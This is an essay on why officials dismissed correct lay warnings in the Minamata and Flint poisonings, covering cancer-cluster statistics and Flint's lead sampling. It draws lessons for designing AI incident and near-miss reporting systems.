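# Why Experts Dismissed Lay Warnings of Environmental Harm, and How AI Incident Reporting Can Avoid the Same Mistake

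## What lay warnings and AI incident reports are

A lay warning is a claim of possible harm from someone with no recognised expertise or official role in the matter, such as a resident who suspects the tap water or a parent who notices an unusual number of sick children on one street. An AI incident report is a similar claim, made to a company, a regulator or a public database, that an artificial intelligence (AI) system has harmed somebody or nearly did. Public agencies have decades of experience with warnings about pollution, much of it bad, and the designers of the newer channels for AI reports can still learn from it.

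In April 2014 the city of Flint, Michigan, switched its drinking water from a Detroit supplier to the Flint River. Residents soon complained about the smell and colour. In June the mayor called the water "a quality, safe product" and said people were wasting money on bottled water, according to a timeline that the news outlet Bridge Michigan compiled from public records. On 13 October General Motors (GM) announced that its engine plant would stop using the water because it rusted engine parts. AP's *GM to stop using Flint River water, costing $400K* reported that the city let the company connect to a neighbouring township's line, which would cost the city about $400,000 a year. On the day of GM's announcement, a state engineer emailed colleagues that the water was "satisfactory", if not optimal, and that missing a factory's limit was no reason to call it "corrosive" for human health.

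GM's rank surely had something to do with this. Jalopnik's *What General Motors Did To Flint* quotes emails in which the city's public works director promised the company "every measure" in August. But GM also had evidence that engineers could use. Its assembly plant was tracking the conductivity of the incoming water within two weeks of the switch, and its engine plant had damaged parts to show. Its request was also easier to grant, because nobody had to concede that the water was unsafe to drink. GM had found a problem with chloride, not lead. The state engineer's distinction between a factory limit and a health limit was reasonable, but it left out the city's lead pipes, which corrosive water also attacks. The city was not adding the treatment that prevents this.

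The contrast raises the practical question of how any institution that takes reports from the public can tell a credible warning from a mistaken one without relying on the rank of the person who brings it. It does not prove that officials should have believed every resident.

### What happens to a report

In May 2014 Lathan Jefferson, a Flint resident, told the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that he and many other people had rashes from the city's new water, and that his doctor also blamed the water. Jefferson was a *lay observer*, someone who notices a possible harm without holding a recognised expert or official role in the matter. He was also the *reporter*, which in incident systems means the person who submits the report, not a journalist. A relative or bystander can also be the reporter.

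Jennifer Crooks, an EPA official who spoke with him, then had to perform *triage*, the first sorting of reports by urgency and next step. Crooks told Jefferson that laboratory results so far met all health-based standards, and suggested that he have his doctor document the rash and take it to the state's environment department. He did not trust the department. *Escalation* means passing a report to people with the power to investigate or act. Crooks emailed an account of the conversation to three colleagues, including a high-ranking official in Washington. This made the complaint available to people with that power, though informing a superior is a weaker step than asking for an investigation.

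A *disposition* is the recorded decision on a report and the reason for it. In Jefferson's case it might have read, "No investigation; results meet the standards." A later reader can check the recorded reason. The first round of testing under the federal lead and copper rule did not begin until July, so results that met the standards in May could provide little evidence about lead.

Someone who tells an institution about a rash has made a report. Forty such reports from streets served by the same water main would form a *signal*, a pattern that justifies investigation but does not prove a cause. A *false alarm* is a report or signal that an institution pursues but that turns out not to reflect the suspected harm. For example, a street with five cancer cases may prove to have about as many as its residents' ages predict. A *missed warning* is a report of a real harm that the institution closes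 or ignores. Michigan Public's *Lead-Laced Water In Flint* (2016) describes one. A city test in February 2015 found 104 parts per billion of lead in the water at Lee Anne Walters's home, against a federal limit of 15, and in July a state spokesman dismissed the reading as an "outlier". At triage, a future false alarm and a future missed warning can look exactly alike, and they can be distinguished only with later evidence.

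### Exposure, expected cases and chance

Epidemiologists, who study disease in populations, have long dealt with this problem. Most examinations of unusual cancer patterns in the United States begin with a concern from outside the health department, according to the federal guidance for state and local agencies, *Guidelines for Examining Unusual Patterns of Cancer and Environmental Concerns* (Foster, Lavery and colleagues, 2026). About half of the agencies surveyed for the guidance received one to five such inquiries a year, and 6% received more than 25.

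*Exposure* is contact with the suspected cause, such as drinking from a contaminated tap. Investigators often cannot measure it directly, so they use a substitute such as distance from the site. The *denominator* is the number of people exposed, which investigators need to turn a count of cases into a rate. Twelve sick people are 6% of 200 drinkers but only 0.006% of 200,000.

Investigators then compare the number of cases they observe with the number they would expect. The usual measure is the standardised incidence ratio, which is the observed number divided by the expected number. To find the expected number, they multiply the number of people in each age group by that group's disease rate in a reference population, typically the whole state, and add up the results. *Appendix A*, a statistical supplement from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), works through an example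 county. At the state rate of one case per thousand, the county's 20,000 people in their forties should have 20 cases, and the older groups bring the expected total to 656. The county has 650 cases, so its ratio is 0.99.

Counts also vary by chance, so a ratio above 1 proves little by itself. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of ratios reasonably compatible with the data. The CDC calculates it as (√O ± 0.98)² / E. If the interval excludes 1, researchers conventionally call the result *statistically significant*, which means only that chance alone would seldom produce a ratio so far from 1.

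The table applies the formula to the example county, to two hypothetical places where people have twice the normal risk, and to a real cluster that members of the public reported at a broadcasting studio in Brisbane. The studio's figures come from *Bayesian versus frequentist statistical inference for investigating a one-off cancer cluster*. The formula is approximate for counts as small as the studio's and the small town's, and exact methods would be more accurate.

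| Place | Expected | Observed | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example county, cancers | 656 | 650 | 0.99 | 0.92 to 1.07 |
| Small town, doubled risk | 3 | 6 | 2.0 | 0.72 to 3.92 |
| Large city, doubled risk | 300 | 600 | 2.0 | 1.84 to 2.16 |
| Brisbane studio, breast cancers | 1.6 | 10 | 6.25 | 2.98 to 10.7 |

People in the small town face the same danger as people in the city, but the town's interval includes 1. With three cases expected, the town would need at least eight for a significant result. If its true average is six, that happens only about one time in four. Otherwise, an honest investigator would report no significant excess even though the town's risk is doubled. *Detecting cancer clusters in a regional population with local cluster tests* found the same thing in simulations that doubled the risk of lung cancer in selected areas. The intervals for the rural clusters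 clearly included 1, while those for the urban clusters were much narrower.

A study's *power* is its probability of detecting an effect that exists. Researchers typically plan studies to accept a 5% chance of a false positive and a 20% chance of missing a real effect of a given size, so they already tolerate a higher risk of missed warnings than of false alarms. They can meet these targets when they can recruit enough people, but a community investigation is limited to the people who live there.

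It is also easy to make the opposite error and see harm where there is none. If 1,000 communities where nothing is wrong are tested, about 50 will give significant results, roughly half of them showing more cases than expected. Residents who notice a cluster have in effect picked their own street out of thousands. Chance would produce the Brisbane figure in about one in 140,000 workplaces with the same expected count, but even that is a little less overwhelming given how many workplaces and kinds of cancer there are.

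Foster and colleagues warn that changing the area studied can create a cluster or hide one. In the lung cancer simulations, a doubled risk in a few census tracts shrank to a ratio between 1.06 and 1.35 when the researchers measured it over whole communities. A total can also hide an excess in one age group. The CDC's example county has an unremarkable number of cases overall, but 50 among people in their forties, where the state rate predicts 20. For most adult cancers, decades may pass between exposure and diagnosis, by which time many of the people exposed have moved away.

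### AI incidents and near misses

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system allegedly caused or contributed to harm. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, such as when a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine and a pharmacist notices before the patient takes it.

Definitions of an AI incident differ in how much they include. The AI Incident Database, a public collection that accepts submissions from anyone, covers any "alleged harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment that implicates an AI system. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, counts only events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. Its list of harms includes injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and damage to property, communities or the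 environment. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* puts potential dangers in a separate class, "AI hazards". *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) treats this split between realised and potential harm as the main division among current definitions. Legal definitions are narrower than the OECD's.

For lay reporters, the word "alleged" probably matters more than "near". Under the OECD's wording, an event counts only once someone has established that the AI system led to the harm, which a person using a chatbot at home can seldom do. The database's wording allows entries before anyone has established the cause, though some will turn out to be wrong. The difference may be smaller in practice, because the OECD's own monitor finds its cases in reputable news media, where a journalist has presumably already done some work to establish the cause.

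The argument for collecting near misses is that they can warn of serious incidents. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) says that every serious incident may have milder antecedents. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries routinely collect near misses, while AI has no widely adopted equivalent. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine reporting systems in such industries, includes the degree to which a risk has materialised among its seven design choices. An institution that accepts near misses will also have many more reports to sort, most of them involving no injury.

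An incident also differs from a report, since one incident may have hundreds of individual reports, or none from the people it affected. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) cites a database entry on the New Orleans police, who used banned facial-recognition software. The entry covers the department's general use of the system rather than a particular mistaken match.

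Outside reports matter for AI because developers cannot test for everything before release. Evaluations test for failures that somebody anticipated, under controlled conditions, but the public uses the system in ways nobody planned. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) stresses that a reporting system can pick up new kinds of harm without a regulator having to specify them beforehand. Automated monitoring helps but leaves gaps. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. That figure covers faults in running cloud services, and the people reporting them may not have been lay users, so it is only indirect evidence about people harmed in conversations with a chatbot. Their stronger point is that a company may be unable to detect harms spread thinly over many people unless those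 people report them.

### Where the comparison with pollution breaks down

The federal definition of a cancer cluster requires a group of people, a geographic area and a period of time. A polluted well supplies all three. It has a specific location, the households that use it form a countable and fairly fixed population, and neighbours can compare their tap water.

An AI model's users have no such neighbourhood, since they may live on different continents and never meet. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025), which is about discrimination by automated systems, asks how a person who suffers harm can know whether it was an isolated event or part of a pattern. Usually the person has no way to know. The model also changes, so two people who complain about the same product in March and in May may have used different versions, and the version that did the damage may be gone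 by the time anyone looks. Foster and colleagues allow investigators to draw the boundary around a water distribution system instead of a county when the exposure follows that system. For AI the equivalent boundary might be a model version or a particular app built on it, but the field has not even agreed on how to count one model's harm when it is spread over many people and deployments.

The denominator, the number of people exposed, is harder to find. A city knows roughly how many people drink its water, but the number who used a given version of a chatbot for a given purpose is recorded only by the company, if at all. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* lists better exposure reporting among the requirements for accurate monitoring. When a product has a very large number of users, some will fall ill or suffer a crisis while using it by coincidence, and a count of reports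 alone cannot distinguish those cases from harm the product caused.

Many AI harms are never counted. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes a funnel of six stages. Someone must be able to detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure, make a record that survives and get that record to a person who reports it. A database must then pick up the report and find it within scope. If half the harms at each stage passed to the next, one in 64 would be counted. The paper gives the example of a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country. No claimant can afford to pursue the case, no journalist covers it, and the lender replaces the system before anyone identifies the pattern.

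AI harms are in some respects easier to investigate than environmental ones. A conversation with a chatbot can leave a transcript, while nobody kept a record of what came out of each Flint tap in 2014, and some harms from a conversation may appear within days instead of decades. However, companies do not always keep enough of the context, and keeping it raises privacy problems. A transcript also shows only what the system wrote. It is harder to establish whether the words caused the harm, because a chatbot's output depends partly on what the user typed, while a well gives much the same water to everyone who draws from it.

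## Minamata and Flint: correct warnings that officials rejected

In the summer of 1954 the people of Modō, a fishing village of about 120 households in the Japanese city of Minamata, asked city hall to exterminate their mice. The mice had multiplied because the village's hundred or so cats had gone mad and died. Families adopted cats from elsewhere, and those died too. The regional newspaper ran the story on 1 August and noted that pesticides were an unlikely cause, since Modō had no rice paddies. Takamine (2022) points out in *A Social History of Minamata Disease* how much evidence this short article contained. The cats ate fish, as the villagers did, and the deaths of the new cats meant that the cause was in the village. But the villagers had asked for help with mice, and a clerk who read only the request would have seen a pest problem.

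Local fishermen had been in dispute with Chisso, the chemical company that dominated Minamata, since before 1926, when their cooperative accepted 1,500 yen in return for never complaining again. In 1952 Reiji Miyoshi, a Kumamoto Prefecture fisheries official, surveyed the waters at local people's request. He wrote that it would be desirable to analyse the factory's wastewater "if it becomes necessary", but the prefecture took no further action.

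### Minamata: twelve years from the first report to an official cause

The investigation began after a doctor, Hajime Hosokawa, the director of Chisso's own hospital, told the city's public health centre on 1 May 1956 about an outbreak of an unknown disease of the nervous system. His patients included two young sisters. Researchers from Kumamoto University took up the problem in August and had concluded by November that the disease was not contagious and came from eating fish and shellfish contaminated with some heavy metal, according to *Determination of the cause of Minamata disease*, a chronology by Japan's national institute for the disease (NIMD). The authorities had recognised 52 patients by the end of that year.

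Six months after Hosokawa's report, investigators knew how people were being poisoned but not what the poison was. In February 1957 the university group called for measures to ban fishing in Minamata Bay. In April the head of the health centre, Hasuo Itō, fed fish and shellfish from the bay to a cat, which fell ill ten days later. In August the prefecture asked the Ministry of Health whether it could ban the sale of the bay's fish under the Food Sanitation Act, citing an earlier case of poisonous clams in another prefecture. The ministry replied that the act did not apply, because there was no clear evidence that all the fish and shellfish in the bay had become toxic. Takamine points out that the prefecture could have met that standard only by testing every fish in the bay.

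In July 1958 Chisso made a similar demand for proof, telling the ministry that nobody should suspect its wastewater until somebody had identified the poison. The poison was hard to identify because the sludge and the fish contained more than ten harmful substances, and researchers spent two years on manganese, selenium and thallium. In September 1958 Chisso moved the outlet of its acetaldehyde plant from the bay to the mouth of the Minamata River. The first patient among residents of the river mouth was found the following March, and more soon followed. Chisso had unintentionally tested whether its wastewater caused the disease, and the new cases were fairly good evidence that it did.

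On 22 July 1959 the university group announced that the likely poison was organic mercury, in which mercury is bound to carbon. Its evidence was that the patients' symptoms resembled those in foreign reports of mercury poisoning, that cats fed organic mercury developed the same disease, and that mercury was flowing out of Chisso's drains. Chisso objected that its plant used only inorganic mercury, and that nobody had extracted organic mercury from the fish or shown that the plant's process could produce it. This was a real gap, and chemists could not yet measure organic mercury accurately. In 1961 Uchida reported extracting a methylmercury compound from the bay's shellfish, and in 1962 Irukayama extracted one from residues of the acetaldehyde process, which closed the gap.

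Other theories appeared in the meantime. In September 1959 a director of the Japan Chemical Industry Association supported the theory that an explosive material was responsible. The following April a professor at the Tokyo Institute of Technology proposed poisonous amines, a class of nitrogen compounds, although by then a conference of psychiatrists and neurologists already favoured organic mercury. Even if wrong, both theories were useful to Chisso because they made the science look unsettled.

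Chisso had better evidence than any of these critics. In July 1959 Hosokawa began mixing wastewater from the acetaldehyde process directly into cats' food, and in October one of them, now known as cat 400, developed the disease. Chisso kept the result secret. In November it told him to stop the experiments and gave a visiting parliamentary delegation a written rebuttal of the mercury theory. One cat was not conclusive. Repeating the experiment might have settled the question, but Chisso did not let him resume until August 1960. In 1961 the company's own chemists found organic mercury in the wastewater. Hosokawa finally described the experiment in the patients' lawsuit, when he was ill with cancer, and Takamine calls his testimony decisive.

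The town was divided. On 2 November 1959 some 2,000 fishermen gathered to demand an end to the discharge and broke into the factory, and more than 100 people were injured. Within a week about 50 representatives of 28 local organisations, including the labour unions and the chamber of commerce, asked the governor not to stop the discharge. Chisso's plant supplied half the city's tax revenue. Even some people who had the disease took the plant's side, without knowing about cat 400.

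That month a Ministry of Health subcommittee also blamed organic mercury. At a cabinet meeting the next day, Hayato Ikeda, the minister for international trade and industry, said it was too early to conclude that the mercury came from the Minamata plant, and the government disbanded the subcommittee. In December the patients signed an agreement under which Chisso paid "sympathy" money, including 300,000 yen to the family of each person who had died, without accepting responsibility. The patients also gave up any further claim even if the factory later proved to be the cause, a term that a court struck down in 1973. Chisso installed new wastewater treatment equipment the same month. The equipment did not remove methylmercury, but people who did not know this must have thought the problem was largely solved.

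A second outbreak reopened the question of what caused the disease. In 1965 doctors found 26 patients in Niigata, on the other side of the country, where a Showa Denko factory used the same process as Chisso. The disease was now much harder to attribute to something peculiar to Minamata Bay. The ministry blamed the Niigata factory in 1967, and in September 1968 the government finally acknowledged that methylmercury from Chisso's plant had caused Minamata disease. Chisso had stopped making acetaldehyde earlier that year, so the admission no longer threatened production.

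By then, fourteen years had passed since the villagers' request about the mice, and more than twelve since Hosokawa's report. In 2004 the Supreme Court of Japan ruled that the national and prefectural governments had acted unlawfully by failing to restrict the discharge by the end of 1959. The chemists established how the factory produced organic mercury only after that date, so by the court's standard officials did not need to know this before they acted.

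### Who counts as a Minamata patient

In December 1959 the Ministry of Health set up a council of doctors to examine applicants and decide who qualified for the sympathy payments. People had to apply for themselves, and the doctors had to agree unanimously. The council was created to distribute charity, but Takamine traces the present certification system, which controls access to compensation, back to it.

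India Environment Portal's *Chronology of a nightmare* (1997) lists a broader diagnosis of Minamata disease and a rapid increase in reported patients in 1971. In March 1973 the Minamata patients won their lawsuit against Chisso. Under an agreement that July, the company owed each certified patient 16 to 18 million yen, so each new certification brought it closer to bankruptcy.

In July 1977 the national Environment Agency issued stricter criteria. An applicant needed a history of exposure and a loss of sensation, typically numbness in the hands and feet. Numbness was the most common sign of the disease, but it no longer sufficed. The applicant also had to show one of these combinations:

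- a definite loss of coordination, which doctors call ataxia
- suspected ataxia, together with either poor balance or a narrowed field of vision in both eyes
- a narrowed field of vision in both eyes, together with other eye or ear signs of damage to the brain
- suspected ataxia, together with other signs that as a whole pointed to organic mercury

Requiring a combination of signs has a medical rationale, because diabetes and spinal damage can also cause numbness, and an unrelated illness is less likely to produce the whole combination. However, the required combinations resemble the severe poisoning doctors saw in the 1950s. A person exposed to less mercury from fish over many years might have only the numbness, and the criteria would usually exclude that person. The criteria reduced false positives but missed more real cases, and nobody had examined the whole exposed population to find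 out how many.

About 3,000 people have received certificates in the two affected regions. Tens of thousands more have received smaller payments or medical benefits under a 1995 political settlement and a 2009 special law, neither of which required certification. Takamine quotes a bureaucrat who asked in a discussion of relief, "How many people and how much?" Takamine thinks that question has governed the whole history of the disease.

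The courts have repeatedly applied a broader standard than the criteria. In its 2004 ruling, the Supreme Court let stand a lower court's award to people who did not meet them. In April 2013, it held that the authorities could certify a person whose only sign was sensory loss if the evidence as a whole, including exposure, supported the diagnosis. The environment ministry responded with guidance on weighing such evidence but kept the 1977 combinations of symptoms.

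In September 2023 the Osaka District Court recognised all 128 plaintiffs, whom earlier relief schemes had left out, as having Minamata disease. The court relied heavily on epidemiological comparisons of exposed and unexposed populations. *国が控訴｢水俣病訴訟｣本質は食中毒事件の新見解 環境省は｢科学ではない｣と大阪判決を問題視* (河野, 2023) reports that the state appealed and the Environment Ministry objected that the ruling was not scientific. Two further rulings followed in spring 2024. The Kumamoto District Court recognised 25 of 144 plaintiffs as having the disease but dismissed every claim because too much time had passed. The Niigata court recognised 26 of 47 and held the company liable, but not the state.

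Appeals from all three rulings were still before higher courts in 2025. The disagreement is partly about what counts as evidence. The ministry wants each person diagnosed from their own signs. The Osaka court was willing to draw conclusions about individuals from evidence about the group. It reasoned that if numbness is many times more common among people who ate the fish, the fish probably caused most of the numbness in that group.

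Relations between the ministry and the victims remain poor. At a meeting with the environment minister in May 2024, ministry staff switched off the microphones of victims' representatives who spoke for more than three minutes. The minister later apologised. The subtitle of Dialogue for People's *水俣病事件、続く不条理* is a question about why this happened. May 2026 was the 70th anniversary of Hosokawa's report.

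### Flint: a resident's readings and an EPA insider

In Flint, officials took about a year and a half to accept the warning. LeeAnne Walters did more than any other resident to get them to accept it. Her tap water tested at 104 parts per billion (ppb) of lead in February 2015. After the switch to river water, her iron filter, which used to last six months, needed replacing every few weeks and eventually every 6 to 14 days. Her family stopped drinking the water in late 2014. On 3 March 2015 the city tested again with the filter removed and measured 397 ppb. The lead in one of her young sons' blood rose from 2 micrograms per decilitre in 2012 to 6.5 in March 2015. These details come from the timeline attached to *Interim Report on High Lead Levels in Flint Michigan* (2015).

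On 25 February Walters had called the EPA. Jennifer Crooks, the official who had handled Lathan Jefferson's rash complaint the year before, wrote to state engineers the next day to ask whether they could assume that the lead was confined to Walters's area or whether it was more widespread. Miguel Del Toral, who managed drinking-water regulations in the EPA's Midwest office, joined the exchange. His emails appear in *Chronology of MDEQ E-mails, along with select MDEQ Public Statements* (Roy and Edwards, 2015), a collection of documents released under freedom of information law. He explained that readings as high as Walters's usually come from lead particles that break off inside pipes. People tend to dismiss such readings as anomalies because the particles come loose only occasionally, but he considered this a normal part of corrosion. He also asked what treatment Flint was using to prevent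 corrosion.

In March the Michigan Department of Environmental Quality, the state regulator, told the EPA that the lead came from Walters's own plumbing. Walters had already said that all her pipes were plastic, and Del Toral's office confirmed this when it inspected the house on 27 April. The next day investigators took 30 water samples, in which lead averaged 2,429 ppb and reached 13,200 ppb. The water had been shut off for most of April and had stood in the supply pipe, so these levels were not typical of what the family had been drinking, but the samples helped to locate the source. Lead levels rose and fell with those of phosphate, which Detroit had added to its water to form a protective crust inside pipes. This suggested that the crust was breaking up. Part of the pipe connecting the house to the water main was lead, and after the city replaced that pipe in May, lead levels at her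 taps were low.

The question of treatment mattered more for everybody else. On 1 May Patrick Cook, a state engineer, replied that the federal lead and copper rule allowed a large system two six-month rounds of testing before the state decided whether its corrosion control was adequate. He added that Flint would change water sources in just over a year, so requiring a study now would be "of little to no value". But Flint had stopped the corrosion treatment that Detroit provided. People would drink river water without it while the state waited, even if the delay might have been sensible for scheduling a study.

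On 24 June Del Toral sent his supervisor a memo setting all this out, *High Lead Levels in Flint, Michigan* (Del Toral, 2015), and copied four state officials. He wrote that Flint had no corrosion control and that lead pipes were common throughout the city, so Walters's house was unlikely to be unique. Tests requested by residents had already found high lead elsewhere. He also predicted that the official samples would probably miss the problem because of the way the city collected them. This prediction was perhaps his most useful contribution, because officials could no longer cite a reassuring test result against Walters without first answering his criticism of the test.

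After the memo became public in July, Brad Wurfel, the state department's spokesman, said that anyone worried about lead in Flint's water "can relax". He cited preliminary results from at least 170 homes. Langkjær-Bain reports in *The murky tale of Flint's deceptive water data* that he also dismissed the memo as the work of a "rogue employee". Walters later testified that she tried to hand a copy to Liane Shekter-Smith, who ran the state's drinking-water office. According to Carmody's *Flint activist testifies about frustration with DEQ officials*, Walters said that Shekter-Smith refused it, called the report flawed and told her there would be no final version.

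The EPA did not defend Del Toral either. A spokesperson said the memo had leaked before the agency could "verify and assess the extent" of the problem, according to Michigan Public's *Leaked internal memo shows federal regulators concerns about lead in Flint's water* (2015). His regional administrator, Susan Hedman, apologised for the leak. Del Toral had expertise, an official position and a resident's well-documented case, but he had no authority to order treatment.

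### How 18 parts per billion became 11

The state was waiting for the official result of tests done between January and June 2015. Under the lead and copper rule, a city must act if the *90th percentile* of its samples is above 15 ppb, which roughly means that more than one home in ten exceeds that level. To find the 90th percentile, the city lists its readings from lowest to highest and takes the one whose position in the list is 0.9 times the number of samples.

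SAS's *Quantiles and the Flint water crisis* (2017) lists all 71 water samples that Flint collected. Thirteen contained no detectable lead, and most of the others were below 10 ppb. The ten highest readings were 11, 13, 18, 20, 21, 22, 29, 43, 43 and 104 ppb. The legal limit of 15 ppb applies to the 90th percentile, which is the 64th reading in ascending order because 71 × 0.9 is 63.9. That reading was 18 ppb, so the city had exceeded the limit.

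The state then told the city to exclude two samples, the 104 ppb reading from Walters's kitchen and one of 20 ppb. That left 69 readings, and 69 × 0.9 is 62.1, so the 90th percentile became the 62nd reading, 11 ppb. The change is so large because there were no readings between 13 and 18 ppb, a range that includes the limit.

| Samples counted | Number | Number × 0.9 | Position used | 90th percentile |
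|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 71 | 63.9 | 64th | 18 ppb |
| Without either the 20 or the 104 | 70 | 63.0 | 63rd | 13 ppb |
| Without both | 69 | 62.1 | 62nd | 11 ppb |

Other accounts give slightly different figures because there are several ways to handle a position that falls between two readings. SAS gets 18 for the full set and 13 for the reduced set, and Langkjær-Bain gets almost 19 and 12. All of them put the full set above 15 and the reduced set below it. The method matters more if only one high sample is removed. Michigan Public's *How dropping two of Flint's lead test numbers changed things* (2015) put that result at 15.5 ppb, the average of the 63rd and 64th readings, which is still above the limit. If the 63rd reading alone counts, as the multiplication implies, removing one sample would have been enough for Flint to pass.

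The state denied altering the test to get a passing result. It said it excluded Walters's sample because her house had a filter and so did not qualify as a worst-case home, and the other sample because it came from a business. Both reasons had some basis in the rule, which calls for samples from high-risk homes. But a filter should lower a lead reading, so 104 ppb in filtered water was more alarming than the same reading in unfiltered water.

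The state also applied the rule unevenly. The city was supposed to sample homes with lead pipes, but officials later admitted they did not know which homes had them. Some of the low readings probably came from homes that did not belong in the sample either, and removing those would have raised the percentile. Barry Nussbaum, a former chief statistician of the EPA, told Langkjær-Bain that investigators should ask why a properly measured outlier is so high instead of deleting it.

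Even without any exclusions, 71 samples were too few to show whether the city's 90th percentile was below 15 ppb. SAS calculates a 95% confidence interval of 8 to 43 ppb for the 90th percentile of the reduced set. An official who saw that interval could not have told residents that the city was safely below 15. However, the rule required only a single figure. The city had originally aimed for 100 samples, but the state accepted a minimum of 60 because Flint's population had fallen below 100,000.

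The way residents collected the water probably lowered the readings too. The city told them to run the cold tap for at least five minutes, then let the water stand for at least six hours before filling the bottle. Lead dissolves into water while it sits in a pipe, and loose particles gather there. Running the tap the night before, called *pre-flushing*, washes out the old water and many of the particles, so the sample contains mainly what has accumulated since. Families who did not flush their taps every evening would drink water that the test never measured. The sample bottles also had narrow necks, so people had to fill them from a trickle, which dislodges less material than a fully open tap.

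Nobody knows how much pre-flushing affected the lead readings in Flint. In a Chicago study that Del Toral helped to conduct, published in 2013, readings were higher without pre-flushing at most sites, but the difference was not statistically significant. When New York City's schools stopped running a two-hour flush the night before testing, the share of outlets above 15 ppb rose from 1% to about 9% in the first third of schools retested. The state regulator told the EPA that the federal rule did not prohibit pre-flushing. Del Toral agreed, but replied that pre-flushing "negates the intent of the rule", which was to find the worst cases.

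### The evidence that changed the state's position

Walters had also written to Marc Edwards, an engineer at Virginia Tech who had investigated lead in the water of Washington, DC. In August and September 2015, his team and Flint residents distributed 300 sampling kits and got 271 back. Nearly 17% of the samples (45) contained more than 15 ppb of lead. The 90th percentile was 26.8 ppb and the highest reading was 158 ppb. Residents expected accusations of tampering, so they devised a way for each householder to seal and sign the kit.

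Wurfel told a reporter by email that the Virginia Tech group specialised in finding lead and would "pull that rabbit out of that hat everywhere they go". The remark was dismissive, but the email also contained serious objections. Flint had at least 15,000 old homes with lead plumbing, and a team might well have found lead there when the city still used Detroit's water. Nobody had comparable samples from before the switch. The participants were also volunteers, who may have had more reason than their neighbours to worry. These objections could not excuse the city's water, because the legal limit applied whatever the level had been before, and the official test was supposed to concentrate on high-risk homes, which the volunteers could not identify.

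Wurfel had raised a better objection a few days earlier. If the water contained so much lead, he said, the state's blood tests of children should have shown a rise in lead. Mona Hanna-Attisha, a Flint paediatrician, looked for that rise in hospital records. On 24 September she announced that the share of young children with elevated blood lead had nearly doubled since the switch. The version she published with three colleagues in the *American Journal of Public Health* compared 736 Flint children under five tested in the first part of 2013 with 737 tested in the same months of 2015. The share with at least 5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood rose from 2.4% to 4.9%. It rose from 4.0% to 10.6% in the neighbourhoods with the most lead in their water, and did not change significantly outside the city.

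In absolute terms, this was a difference of about 18 children in the city sample, too few to support much of a conclusion alone. The finding was persuasive because the increase was largest where the water was worst, while children on a different supply showed no significant increase. A general change in who got tested, or in exposure to old paint, would not obviously have produced that pattern. Comparing the same months in both years also mattered, because children's blood lead tends to peak in summer. The state health department had similar data all along.

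The city issued its first lead advisory on 25 September, the day after Hanna-Attisha's announcement. State agencies accepted the extent of the problem in early October. Flint returned to Detroit water on 16 October, almost 18 months after the switch and eight months after the first test at Walters's house. Lead exposure continued because the river water had already damaged the pipes.

Flint could have returned to Detroit's water sooner. Members of the governor's staff suggested it in October 2014, and in March 2015 the city council, persuaded by residents, voted to do "all things necessary" to stop using the river. But the state had placed the city under an *emergency manager*, an appointee who could overrule elected officials to repair the city's finances, and the manager refused. The following month, the terms of a state loan effectively prevented the city from switching back without state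 approval.

### What the investigations found, and how officials defended themselves

Governor Rick Snyder appointed an independent task force in October 2015. Its *Flint Water Advisory Task Force—Final Report* (Davis, Kolb and colleagues, 2016) contains 36 findings and assigns primary responsibility to the state environmental department, which "misinterpreted" the federal rule and so prolonged people's exposure. In an earlier letter, the task force had blamed "a regulatory culture of passive technical compliance", as Michigan Public (2015) reported on the day the department's director and Wurfel resigned. That phrase fits the evidence on pre-flushing well, because officials repeatedly asked whether a practice was permitted when residents wanted to know whether the water was safe.

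The task force also blamed the state health department, the EPA and Snyder. The health department had failed to analyse its own blood-lead data promptly and had been reluctant to share them with Hanna-Attisha and Edwards. When the two departments did communicate, their "default position" was that health problems were unrelated to the new water. The EPA had deferred to the state for too long. Snyder had relied on a few officials whose information was often wrong, but he was ultimately accountable for the executive branch's decisions. Davis and colleagues also called the crisis a clear case of environmental injustice and credited residents, journalists and a number of insiders with exposing it.

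The Flint area also had two outbreaks of Legionnaires' disease, a severe pneumonia that people catch from contaminated water droplets. The outbreaks killed 12 people in 2014 and 2015. The task force considered the cause uncertain but thought the management of the river water might have contributed. It criticised the health authorities for not telling the public promptly.

One of the officials' defences was that the federal rule was unclear. Michigan DEQ's *90th Percentile Lead & Copper Calculation*, which explains the department's treatment of Flint's samples in 2018, still criticises the "lack of clarity" in how the rule was written. The task force accepted that the rule might be ambiguous in places, but found no ambiguity on the main point, that the state should have required corrosion control from the start. The Michigan auditor general's preliminary review was more favourable to the officials,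 finding errors but no deliberate wrongdoing, according to Michigan Public's *Independent report confirms state made mistakes, but not "intentional" ones in Flint* (2015). PBS's *Watchdog says EPA delayed Flint emergency order* reported that EPA administrator Gina McCarthy conceded her agency should have been more aggressive, but said it "couldn't get a straight answer" from the state.

Prosecutors tried to establish criminal responsibility and failed. A first team, appointed in 2016, obtained plea deals from several lower-level defendants. Attorney General Dana Nessel replaced that team in 2019. The new team secured indictments of Snyder and eight others on 42 charges, using a procedure in which a single judge hears evidence in secret and acts as the grand jury. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that such a judge had no power to issue indictments, and lower courts dismissed every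 case. It was too late to refile most of the charges.

In August 2026, Nessel published a report of about 100 pages on the investigation. The Michigan Department of Attorney General's *AG Nessel Releases Flint Water Crisis Report* (2026) says that the facts supported a good-faith prosecution, but that the allegations remain unproven and the defendants are presumed innocent. State law required the department to black out evidence that only the grand jury had seen. Most of the report recounts the crisis and officials' slow response, according to Ganun and Collins of the Associated Press. In it, the department also defends its own failed case, so the task force's findings are the better guide to how officials handled the warnings.

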